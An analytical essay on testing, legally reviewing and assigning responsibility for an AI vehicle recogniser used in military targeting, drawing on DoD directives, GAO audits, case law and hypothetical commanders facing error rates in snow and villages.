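The law of war does not set a maximum error rate. A weapons reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. The review of a recogniser depends almost entirely on the third question.

From the army's figures, the lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is lawful to use the recogniser in daylight, over open country without snow, to find vehicles for an analyst to examine. On a road like the one above, a recommendation alone could not count as verifying a target, so the lawyer could advise that analysts need other evidence before they nominate a vehicle. The figures support no conclusion about towns, and in snow they support only the restricted use that Ives allowed.

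By the same figures, if a drone attacked every vehicle the recogniser marked as military, about 20 of its 39 attacks on that road would hit civilian vehicles. A lawyer could hardly approve this, though they might approve the drone for a stretch of desert that all civilians had left.

A legal review covers stated conditions of use. Boothby explains that a reviewer does not have to consider circumstances in which nobody intends to use the weapon, and that further legal advice is needed if the intended circumstances change. Without this rule, a reviewer would have to reject almost every weapon, since even an ordinary rifle can be used unlawfully, for example by firing it at random into a crowd. The conditions must be specific for the rule to work. "Suitable for surveillance operations" would allow almost any use, while "below 3,000 metres, in daylight, outside large towns" gives an officer limits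 to check.

Reviewers also lack the kind of agreed error threshold that Boothby proposes. Directive 3000.09 makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but gives no number. It asks programmes to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Without a number, a lawyer can report that the false alarm rate may be as high as 4.3%, but not whether the department considers that rate acceptable.

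A single error threshold for all systems would not help much, because four errors in a hundred may be tolerable when an analyst has an hour to check each vehicle but not when a battery commander has ten seconds. A threshold based on the share of recommendations that are wrong would be more useful than one based on false alarms alone, but the army would have to estimate the traffic in each area to calculate that share.

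### When a change calls for another test

Directive 3000.09 requires programmes to keep testing a weapon after its initial operational tests. They must check that changes have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. They must also watch for changes in its operating environment that call for more tests. For example, if an enemy starts moving rockets in farm lorries, earlier test results can become misleading even if the software is unchanged.

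Part of the directive concerns a weapon's "operating states", such as searching and attacking in the case of a drone. DOT&E can order tests of each new or revised state, and a change to how a weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system. This suits software with clear modes better than a learned model, because retraining a recogniser can change which lorries it confuses without changing its modes. The general duty to test changes would still apply if the recogniser were part of a weapon.

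For the recogniser, an army could use rules like these:

| Change | New tests | New legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| The company changes the colours on the screen | A short trial with analysts | No |
| The company lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 | Measure detection and false alarms again | Yes, if the error rates exceed those the lawyer relied on |
| Retraining produces version 2.4 | Repeat all earlier tests and add new images | The lawyer compares the new results with the old |
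| A unit wants to use version 2.3 over a large town | An operational test in towns | Yes, because the intended use has changed |
| Its labels start to control an armed drone | Test the drone and recogniser together | A full weapons review |

After retraining, the army should repeat the tests for every approved condition, including those in which the company did not mean to change the software's performance. If the company had tested version 2.3 only for the original complaint, that the software missed military vehicles in snow, it would not have noticed the extra errors on civilian vehicles.

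Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review before deployment is not enough for machine learning, because models can change in service. This concern applies mainly to systems that keep learning or receive frequent updates. They also give the example of Project Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video. Operators who experimented with it later adapted it for targeting. A new use like this can fall outside the original approval even if the model is unchanged. A programme office that reviews only new versions would not notice, so it also needs to ask units what they use the software for.

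### Good results that mislead

Test images are often too similar to the training images. A drone camera may record thirty frames a second, so if engineers shuffle the frames and set aside a tenth for testing, almost every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set. The recogniser can then score well by memorising particular lorries. The engineers should instead set aside whole flights from places that supplied no training images. They should also keep some images unused until they have chosen a final model. If a company trains twenty models and keeps the one with the best test score, that score is partly due to luck and will probably be lower on new images.

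Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that covers every aspect of a battlefield, and they don't think simulation can fully replace such a dataset. This is a strong reason to limit a system to narrow conditions of use, but a weaker reason not to test it, because even an incomplete test can reveal that a system is bad.

An average can also conceal a condition in which the system does badly. Suppose 250 of the 300 civilian vehicles in the army's test were on open roads and 50 were in villages:

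| Place | Civilian vehicles | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open roads | 250 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Villages | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Total | 300 | 6 | 2% |

In a village with 980 civilian and 20 military vehicles, a 10% rate would produce 98 false recommendations, and only about one recommendation in six would be right. Because the sample had only 50 vehicles, the true village rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The lawyer needs the separate figures because the specimen record allows use over villages, and the average would make that look safe. Testers should choose the groups before they see the results. If they divide 300 vehicles into enough groups afterwards, some will look bad by chance.

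A careful test result is of little use to an analyst who never receives it. The programme office may have the full report while the unit learns only that version 2.3 "passed". Commanders rely on the limits in a system's official documents, so they may miss a limit that appears only in the test report. The recogniser's test result for villages could appear on the analyst's screen whenever the drone is over one.

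### Cuts to the American test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the services that want the weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, William LaPlante, who ran acquisition under President Biden, justified this independence by saying that somebody has to confirm that a service tested a weapon properly, and "you may not get that from the program management".

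On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and told the office to keep performing its legal duties.

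Sources differ on the size of the original staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of 126 authorised civilian posts were filled. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The office may have regained some posts since then, because a breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) totals 45 civilian positions in January 2026.

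GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They believed troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". This is evidence of a greater risk, but GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts.

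The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The smaller staff explains only part of the fall, since Breaking Defense reports that some programmes were also cancelled or merged. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route called the middle tier, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Staff worried that the services might choose this route to avoid some operational tests.

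A small programme like the recogniser would probably never have been on the list. The cuts could still affect small weapon programmes, because Directive 3000.09 relies on DOT&E to oversee test standards and set rules for collecting data after fielding. If the office has too few people to do this, each programme will be freer to decide what counts as enough testing.

In an August letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked him to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They cited a law for fiscal 2026 that requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. They argued that GAO's audit showed the department was not meeting this requirement.

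Warren and Norcross also objected that the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website by 31 July. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This danger is plausible because software can now combine small facts from thousands of pages. But the reports had been public for years, and in mid-August the watchdog group POGO found that they were still accessible on the department's site and only the links had been removed. POGO has since republished them.

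Readers with a departmental access card can still open the reports, so the removal should not keep most American officers from seeing test results. It has more effect on the public, outside researchers and allied officers, who may have had no other source of information on how an American weapon performed.

### Test methods on order

The department's test policies had problems before these disputes. In December 2025, GAO reported that they did not fully reflect good practice, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and asking users for feedback. The policies for software were better than those for major weapons. GAO made thirteen recommendations and said the department fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of them.

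President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, could supply some of what is missing. In it, the White House ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. Two White House officials review the methods first, and publication follows only "where appropriate", so the finished methods might remain secret.

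The memorandum does define two qualities that such methods would have to measure. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", and the army's trial over open country tested this. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for, so the army would also have to fly the recogniser over snow and towns. NSPM-11 also calls for a plan that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

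Standard methods would make it easier to compare two companies' recognisers, and harder for either company to choose the test that favours its product. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that a standard "is only as good as the means to verify it", and lists skilled people and research money among those means. A method that required 149 snowy lorries would depend on them too, since a test team would have to find the lorries, film them and check every label.

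## What the law holds a commander responsible for

A lawyer's approval allows an army to issue the recogniser, but it does not determine who is responsible for an attack that goes wrong. A commander may face trial for an order they gave or for failing to stop a subordinate's crime. The armed forces may discipline a commander whose carelessness was not criminal, and the state may owe compensation even if it punishes nobody.

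Suppose an American unit uses version 2.3 to watch a snowy road through open country. The recogniser marks a lorry as military, an analyst nominates it, and a major authorises a strike without a second source. The lorry is carrying animal feed, and the strike kills three civilians. About one vehicle in twenty on this road is military, so on the company's winter figures, only 46 of every 103 vehicles the recogniser marks as military really are.

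### Which rules bind an American officer

| Source | Does it bind the United States? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention IV (1907) | Yes | A state answers for all acts of its armed forces |
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | Yes | States must punish people who commit or order the gravest breaches |
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | No, though the US accepts some of its rules as custom | Commanders must prevent and punish breaches by their subordinates |
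| Rome Statute (1998) | No | Set up the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defined the crimes it can try |
| Uniform Code of Military Justice | Yes, as a federal statute | Courts martial, for offences from murder to neglect of duty |
| Law of War Manual | As guidance for the department's personnel | The Pentagon lawyers' reading of the law |

The ICC can try crimes committed on its members' territory regardless of the suspect's nationality, but the United States rejects the court's authority over American troops. Both treaties that the United States has not joined would bind a British or Australian major.

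The Pentagon's Manual states in its section on autonomous weapons that the rules on distinction and proportionality "impose obligations on persons" and not on weapons. A working paper submitted to the Geneva talks in 2017, which the Department of Defense publishes, explains that a weapon therefore does not have to determine whether its target is a military objective. Nobody ever expected a homing missile to do so. The people using the weapon must use it in a discriminate and proportionate way.

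The recogniser's "military" label therefore has no legal standing of its own. The major has to decide how much weight to give it as information, and a 2023 revision of the Manual makes that judgement harder to skip. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, American forces have a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A label that is wrong more often than right can hardly overcome that presumption by itself.

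### Committing or ordering a war crime

To convict the major of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove that an unlawful attack took place, that the major carried it out or ordered it, and that the major had the required state of mind. The use of software in the attack does not excuse the major. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) proposes that the use of machines "does not provide a basis for excluding legal responsibility".

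The deaths of civilians do not prove a crime, because the law permits some attacks that foreseeably kill civilians and does not treat every mistake as an offence. Since the major thought the lorry was military, most of the argument would be about the major's state of mind. Lawyers distinguish four:

| State of mind | Meaning | Example with the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The commander means to hit civilians | Using the label as a cover for attacking a lorry the commander believes is civilian |
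| Knowledge | The commander is aware that civilians will be hit in the ordinary course of events | Ordering strikes on every marked vehicle, knowing that most are civilian |
| Recklessness | The commander sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason | Striking one marked lorry despite knowing that snow causes errors |
| Negligence | The commander misses a risk that a careful officer would have noticed | Never opening the page of warnings |

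Courts differ on the least culpable mental state in this table that is enough for a war crime. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and ICC judges have read its phrase "in the ordinary course of events" to mean something close to certainty. For the gravest breaches, Additional Protocol I requires that a person act "wilfully", which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held to include recklessness but not negligence.

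The ICC's standard produces an odd result when the risk is a percentage. For one lorry on the snowy road, the chance that the target is civilian is about 55%, which is a reckless gamble but not a near certainty. If the major ordered ten such strikes, and the errors were independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle would be:

1 − (46/103)¹⁰ = 0.9997

The major would then be practically certain to hit civilians at some point in the series, although not in any single strike. Whether that amounts to knowledge depends partly on whether a court looks at each strike or at the whole series. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), a lawyer who wants new rules for autonomous weapons, takes the narrower view. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, international criminal law currently requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills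 unforeseeably while nobody can observe it is unlikely to face prosecution.

His main example is a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone flew without a link to any human, failed to clear a building and exploded near people running for shelter. He asks, "Who intended those deaths?", since the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim.

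A prosecutor might not need to answer that question. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, agrees that the civilians were not the target but argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets likely amounts to a war crime. On this view, the fault lay in the instruction, which someone gave deliberately before take-off. It would still be hard to convict anyone of the three deaths, because they resulted from a navigation error.

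### Failing to stop a subordinate's crime

Superior responsibility has a long history in American law, even though the United States has not ratified the treaties that codify it. In 1946 the Supreme Court let stand the conviction of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. The Manual still requires commanders to take appropriate measures within their power to prevent violations by the forces they control. Congress also wrote the doctrine into the statute for military commissions, which try foreign enemies. The ordinary military code has no equivalent general offence, so prosecutors at a court martial would usually have to charge an American commander with something else, such as taking part in the crime or neglecting a duty.

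Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make commanders prevent breaches, suppress them and report them. Article 86 provides that a superior may be liable for a subordinate's breach. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor of a military commander must prove that:

1. the commander had effective command or authority over the forces, and control of them
2. those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly
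3. the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or about to
4. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it for investigation.

In the lorry example, the case fails at the second element. The analyst honestly believed the target was military, so no subordinate has committed a crime unless the analyst was reckless and the court accepts recklessness. The recogniser cannot count as the offending subordinate either, because a machine cannot form criminal intent, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2015. If the major had launched an autonomous drone instead, there might have been no human between the order and the explosion.

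Superior responsibility can still apply to the conduct of the people who use the software. Suppose the analysts know that most of the marked vehicles are civilian but approve them anyway, spending three seconds on each to meet a daily quota. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient might find that they are committing crimes. If the major watches this happen and does nothing, the doctrine fits quite well. It fits much less well if the major relies on analysts who are careful but have bad information.

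### Discipline without a war crime

Military law also covers lesser degrees of fault. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial can convict someone of dereliction if they had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and neglected it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone intended harm. If culpable negligence caused an unlawful killing, the charge might be involuntary manslaughter.

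Ives manages the programme and does not command the major, so Ives's condition that a second source must confirm vehicles in snow is not itself an order. If the major's own commander repeats the condition in an order, breaking it can be an offence in itself, even if every lorry turns out to be military. Otherwise, the condition is only evidence of what a careful officer would have done.

Armed forces often prefer administrative penalties to trials. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Military investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because they did not know they were attacking a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people, with penalties that included reprimands and removal from command, but none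 faced criminal charges.

Commanders also bear a stricter kind of responsibility that requires little or no personal fault. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, an essay for the Pentagon's Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, gives the example of a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently collides with another ship. The navy relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. But losing a command is not a criminal conviction. After the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship in 2017 and seven sailors died, the navy charged its captain, who had been in his cabin, with negligent homicide and other offences. It later withdrew the homicide charge, dropped the others in 2019 and censured him.

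A major could therefore lose command because of the lorry even if a prosecutor could not prove a crime. This is probably the most realistic consequence, and the one foreign victims are least likely to regard as justice.

### What the state owes

The United States is responsible for what its armed forces do with the recogniser, whoever wrote the software. It owes reparation under international law only if the act is attributable to the state and breaches an obligation. Neither condition usually requires identifying a guilty individual.

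State responsibility suits failures spread across an organisation. Suppose the programme office sent version 2.3 to the unit without the warning about snow, the training school had not updated its course, and the major's staff had no second drone. Even if nobody involved committed a crime, a claimant could argue that the state as a whole failed to take feasible precautions.

The American reading of the law makes a large exception for accidents and equipment malfunctions. In the 2017 working paper, the Department of Defense takes the position that these do not violate the law of war, even if they kill civilians. That is reasonable when a missile's fin breaks, but less convincing when a recogniser mislabels snow-covered lorries in a way its makers recorded before anyone used it, because an error that the test team measured at 6% is part of how the system normally works.

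Even a strong claim may never reach a court, because states generally have to consent before an international court can hear a case against them. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability, and no officer was court-martialled.

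### Three majors and the same lorry

Three hypothetical officers gave the same order with the same result. Major Dunn knew that the recogniser makes errors in snow. Nobody had told Major Hale about these errors. Major Petrie had a page of warnings in an inbox but did not open it.

Dunn's knowledge does not by itself make her guilty, since gunners and pilots also use equipment with known error rates. In its 2020 commentaries, the United States listed three circumstances that bear on whether a commander may rely on a machine's assessment: how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the commander gives the assessment appropriate weight beside other information, and how urgent the decision is. If the lorry was about to fire rockets at her unit, Dunn could defend acting on a doubtful label. If it was driving along a road and she had an hour to decide, she took a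 serious risk for no good reason, and a court that treats recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict her. If she had found a second source that also turned out to be wrong, her knowledge would help her defence by showing that she understood the weakness and tried to allow for it.

Dunn's responsibility also depends on exactly what she knew. Someone who reads that the recogniser marks 6% of civilian vehicles as military may conclude that its recommendations are 94% reliable, when on this road they are about 45% reliable. That is an honest mistake of fact, which excludes responsibility under the Rome Statute if it means the person lacked the required state of mind. It would not necessarily excuse negligence, particularly if her training had covered the difference between the two figures.

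Hale has the best defence, because American policy and the general law both judge commanders on the information available to them at the time. But that information can come from sources other than the manufacturer. If Hale's analysts had corrected the recogniser about two farm lorries the previous week, he had a reason to doubt it. If he had no warning of any kind, attention should turn to whoever left out the warning about snow. The 2017 working paper accepts that people who engage in wrongdoing while developing or testing a weapon could be held accountable, at least under domestic law. But a criminal court probably wouldn't find wrongdoing by a clerk who forgot an attachment, so it's possible that no one is criminally responsible for the deaths.

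Petrie's case is the most disputed. If Petrie suspected that the page contained a warning and left it unopened in order to deny knowing about it, an American court could treat that deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If Petrie was just too busy to open it, the charge is more likely to be dereliction of duty.

International courts have differed on when superiors can be held responsible for crimes they did not know about. Under Additional Protocol I, the question is whether superiors "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing a breach. In 2001, in a case about the Čelebići prison camp, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges decided that a superior must have had some information that put them on notice, and that failing to look for information was not enough. In 2009, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges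 read the Rome Statute's "should have known" more strictly, as requiring a commander to take active steps to find out. The court later acquitted Bemba on other grounds.

These rulings concern what a commander knew about people, so they apply to software only by analogy. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's test, Petrie would probably be held responsible because the page had arrived, while an officer who had received nothing and asked nothing would not be. Under the ICC's test, both could be held responsible.

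### How records change what a commander should have known

Traceability can move an officer from Hale's position to Petrie's. Before the company wrote down that the recogniser "marks some snow-covered civilian lorries as military", no major could have learned this by asking. Once the unit receives a document containing that sentence, every major who orders a strike in snow has information that should put them on notice. Better records can therefore increase a commander's liability even if neither the software nor the commander's behaviour changes.

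Records can also protect an officer. If the documents limited the recogniser to daylight and open country, and a major stayed within those limits and followed every condition, the record supports the claim that the decision was reasonable. It also draws attention to the people who set the limits. If a contract requires the company to report new faults within 24 hours, a fault counts against the company or the programme office until the notice reaches the unit. After that, the major has to respond to it.

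Under the Yugoslav test, an officer who avoids reading the failure reports may be legally safer than a colleague who reads them, which gives cautious officers a bad reason to prefer ignorance. An army can remove this advantage by ordering commanders to read and sign for a one-page summary before using a new version. Not reading it is then a breach of duty, whichever test an international court might apply.

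The page has to be short because a court should not treat access to a warning as notice of it. It would be unfair to hold that a major in the field should have known of a warning deep in a long file. If an army makes commanders sign for the whole file, the signature mostly protects the programme office.

The range of feasible checks also changes with technology. Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary on automation and the presumption of civilian status, notes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways of gathering and combining information. AI can therefore make the legal standard more demanding as well as harder to meet. For example, if a commander can look up a vehicle's movements over the past week in ten seconds, failing to do so is harder to excuse than when the same search took a team of analysts two days.

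### Proposals for cases that no doctrine fits

Some lawyers would adapt superior responsibility by treating the weapon as a subordinate. A commander who knew that a drone was attacking farm vehicles and did not withdraw it would be liable, although the drone had committed no crime. This approach recognises the commander's failure to intervene. But the doctrine exists because subordinates make their own choices, and a commander who keeps launching a drone known to attack farmers is making the choice personally. A new offence of recklessly deploying a weapon would describe that conduct more accurately.

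*Command Responsibility* (2021) uses the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. The model is appealing because officers already understand the doctrine. They have to train and supervise their people and step in when something is wrong, and one can ask whether a weapon allows them to do the equivalent.

Like the HALO Act, which would designate a commander, other proposals name the responsible people in advance. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan calls for recurring legal reviews signed by legal, technical and operational authorities, and a "responsibility matrix" in each system's logs linking every stage of the system's life to identifiable people. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) combines named roles with audits that use undisclosed benchmarks, so that suppliers cannot prepare their models for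 the test. He analyzes eight cases from 1988 to 2025 and concludes that no single safeguard is enough.

*Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* takes the idea furthest. It proposes that an actor take responsibility for the decisions of a machine that cannot bear responsibility itself, and it ties this role to AI oversight bodies. The proposal concerns decisions to go to war, where a standing body has time to examine the advice. It would be harder to apply to a decision about a lorry that will be out of sight in four minutes.

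Having named people sign for risks helps most before an attack, because it gives them a reason to ask about those risks. After an attack, the signatures show whom to question but not whether those people were at fault.

The law can require compensation without proof of fault. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties on states and liability for the companies that build the systems. Company liability would give the recogniser's maker a strong reason to fix the problem with snow, but it could also lead the maker to record less about the recogniser's failures, unless the law treated missing records as evidence against the maker.

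### Limits set before the attack

Wood (2026), the philosopher who compared AI with sniffer dogs, thinks much of the worry about responsibility rests on a mistaken idea of control. In the March 2026 issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*, he argues that people can remain responsible for weapons that nobody can watch or stop after launch, as long as they set suitable limits beforehand.

Wood gives the everyday example of an office thermostat that learns to keep him comfortable and that he can adjust only in the morning. If he wears a thick sweater on the day a colleague with a medical condition visits, the thermostat will cool the room and may make the colleague ill. Wood says he would still have been in control, but negligent, because he failed to think ahead. Similarly, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun, though not where each bullet lands, and he is using that control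 criminally.

The military version is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibration to recognise its targets. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. An officer who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night when farmers are indoors. Wood calls a weapon used like this "will-extending" because its effects follow from choices its users have made. He contrasts it with systems to which people delegate those choices. He excludes weapons that go on learning after launch and assumes that users act in good faith. He also criticises campaigners who demand human control over each individual attack, since that would rule out missile defences that have worked for decades.

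American diplomats took a similar position in their 2020 commentaries, which described two ways to use an autonomous weapon consistently with distinction: sending it into an area that is itself a military objective, or relying on it to recognise military targets if it does so reliably enough. A limit on the area holds however badly the software recognises targets, provided that navigation works. A limit such as "attack only military vehicles" depends on that recognition. If a major gave that instruction to a drone running version 2.3, the limit would fail more than half the time in snow.

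The Zaporizhzhia drone case is the obvious objection to Wood's argument. The operators chose the type of target and the place, lost contact, and killed three people they had not chosen. His best reply is that they had control and used it badly. They sent an experimental weapon against fuel tanks in a city, and the danger to people nearby was foreseeable even if the exact flight path was not. They are therefore responsible for a reckless launch, but they might not be criminally liable for the deaths under the Rome Statute. Wood's argument is thus stronger on moral responsibility than on criminal liability, and it also depends on the officer knowing about the bulldozers.

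### Audit trails and blame for operators

Filler thinks any accountability gap results from armed forces' own deliberate or negligent choices. He separates traceability, a technical record of how a system reached an output, from accountability, which means having to answer for that output morally and legally. But he believes the record can strengthen accountability, because human decisions in combat have always been opaque, shaped by fear and poor memory. A system that records the information considered and the options rejected may leave better evidence than a tired officer's recollection. In his view, an audit trail "does not absolve a commander of responsibility" but provides evidence for holding them to account.

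He is more worried by what he calls a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and approvals let leaders feel that a system authorised the violence. He wants commanders to understand a system's training data, blind spots and failures before they use it, and regards "unexamined ignorance" as disqualifying. Petrie would fail that standard, and so would Hale if Hale never wondered whether the recogniser had weaknesses. The standard is stricter than criminal law, and probably should be, since an army can refuse someone a command without proving a crime.

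The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives the most serious reason to doubt Filler's optimism. Her 2019 article on "moral crumple zones" compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light suggested to the operators that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent, and the valve was stuck open. Early accounts of the accident still put much of the blame on the operators.

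An audit trail could make this worse. It records the analyst's click and the major's approval with a name and a time to the second, while the decision to drop a lesson on snow from the training course may have left only a calendar entry. An investigator who follows the clearest evidence will focus on the analyst. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, ask whether people in such systems can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". An analyst with three seconds per vehicle may already be close to one, although the log will show a human decision.

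Filler recognises the danger and proposes extending the record upwards, so that every accepted risk and every shortcut can be traced to a person. The law offers some support for this. Under the American position, responsibility depends on a person's role and whether they had the authority to make the decision. An analyst who could not delay a strike or call for another source has a good defence to a criminal charge. But Elish's argument can also excuse too much. Some operators have the time and information to prevent a disaster but don't pay attention, and excusing them would be unfair to their victims. To distinguish them from operators who could not have prevented it, an inquiry needs to know what the operator could have done as well as what they did. Elish's warning applies most strongly to discipline, where an army can reprimand an analyst without meeting the standard of a criminal trial.

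### Whether legality is the right question

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to the terms of this debate. In her September 2026 essay for Ethics & International Affairs' *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, she argues that work on "responsible AI" has concentrated on legal compliance and technical requirements and lost sight of what it means to act ethically. She traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. In her view, it means answering to other people, and it requires treating those affected by violence as humans, not data points. She wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of asking what would make a weapon legally compliant. Schwarz (2025) had already complained in *On the new demise of ethics* that ethics had "taken a leave of absence"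 from militaries that rely on AI.

The recogniser example supports the objection. Suppose the recogniser helps a unit find ten times as many targets as before, and the major checks every one and orders only lawful strikes. The number of people killed may still rise greatly, including civilians whose deaths the rule of proportionality permits. A lawyer who examines the attacks one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them. Under the routes to responsibility described above, no one would have to answer for the decision to fight at that pace.

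The best reply to Schwarz is that, unlike her question, the law provides grounds to convict Dunn, excuse Hale and require a government to pay a farmer's family, and gives officers who disagree about ethics a common minimum standard. A major with four minutes to decide about a lorry also cannot work out whether military AI will make the world more violent. But the ministers and generals who buy the software can consider that question, and so can the officer who decides how many recommendations each shift of analysts must handle.

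## Deciding whether to authorise a use

Before the drone takes off, the major who has to approve any strike must find out what the recogniser gets wrong and look for a second source. Once an analyst nominates a lorry as a target, the major may have only a few minutes to decide, which is too little time to do either.

### Before the drone takes off

Suppose a major has two days in January to find rocket launchers along twelve kilometres of road. The road crosses open country and passes through two villages. The forecast is clear for the first day, with snow on the second. The major could write down decisions like these:

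| Question | What the staff find | What the major decides |
|---|---|---|
| Do the conditions match the tests? | Yes on the open road on day one; poor results in villages; a known fault in snow | Use version 2.3 on the open road on day one. Elsewhere, use it only to decide where to look |
| Which targets, where and until when? | The recogniser marks any military vehicle, including ambulances | Analysts may nominate only rocket launchers, on this road, until 16:00. A nomination lapses if they lose sight of the vehicle |
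| What independent check is available? | Scouts near the road; a second drone, if the wind allows | Scouts or the second drone's crew must identify each vehicle |
| Who can stop it? | Analysts can reject a recommendation but cannot switch off the software | The shift leader may switch it off without asking. Anyone may halt a strike |
| When will the unit refuse to use it? | The second drone cannot fly in heavy snow | Refuse if there is no second source in snow, if the software version has changed, or if 15 of the last 20 checked recommendations were wrong |

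A check is independent only if it could produce a different answer from the recogniser's. A second analyst watching the same blurred video will probably make the same mistake. The second drone's crew has a better view, but if someone tells them to "confirm the military lorry", they know which answer the unit expects. The shift leader should give them only a location and ask what they see.

The limit of 15 errors in 20 recommendations allows for the system's normal error rate, which was about half on the busy road in the army's tests. At that rate, 15 or more errors would occur by chance in only about one in fifty sets of 20. If that many occur on the first morning, the traffic or the software probably differs from what the major planned for.

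Refusing to use the recogniser doesn't have to end the operation. Analysts can search the video themselves, although they will cover less road.

### Approving a target and launching a weapon

With the recogniser, the major approves a strike on one particular vehicle and can ask what it is, who is near it and whether it has moved. An officer who launches a weapon that selects its own targets has no particular vehicle to ask about, so the officer has to judge every vehicle the weapon might meet before it stops.

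Suppose an army put the recogniser in an armed drone, and a weapons review approved it. If the false alarm rate is f and the drone meets m civilian vehicles, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^m

At the 2% error rate measured without snow, a drone that meets five civilian vehicles has about a 10% chance of attacking at least one. If the officer lets it search for three times as long and it meets fifteen, the chance is 26%. At the 10% rate measured in villages, the chance is 41% with only five vehicles. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Limits on area and time matter so much in this decision because the risk grows with the number of civilian vehicles the drone meets, so the officer needs to know how much civilian traffic to expect as well as how the software performs.

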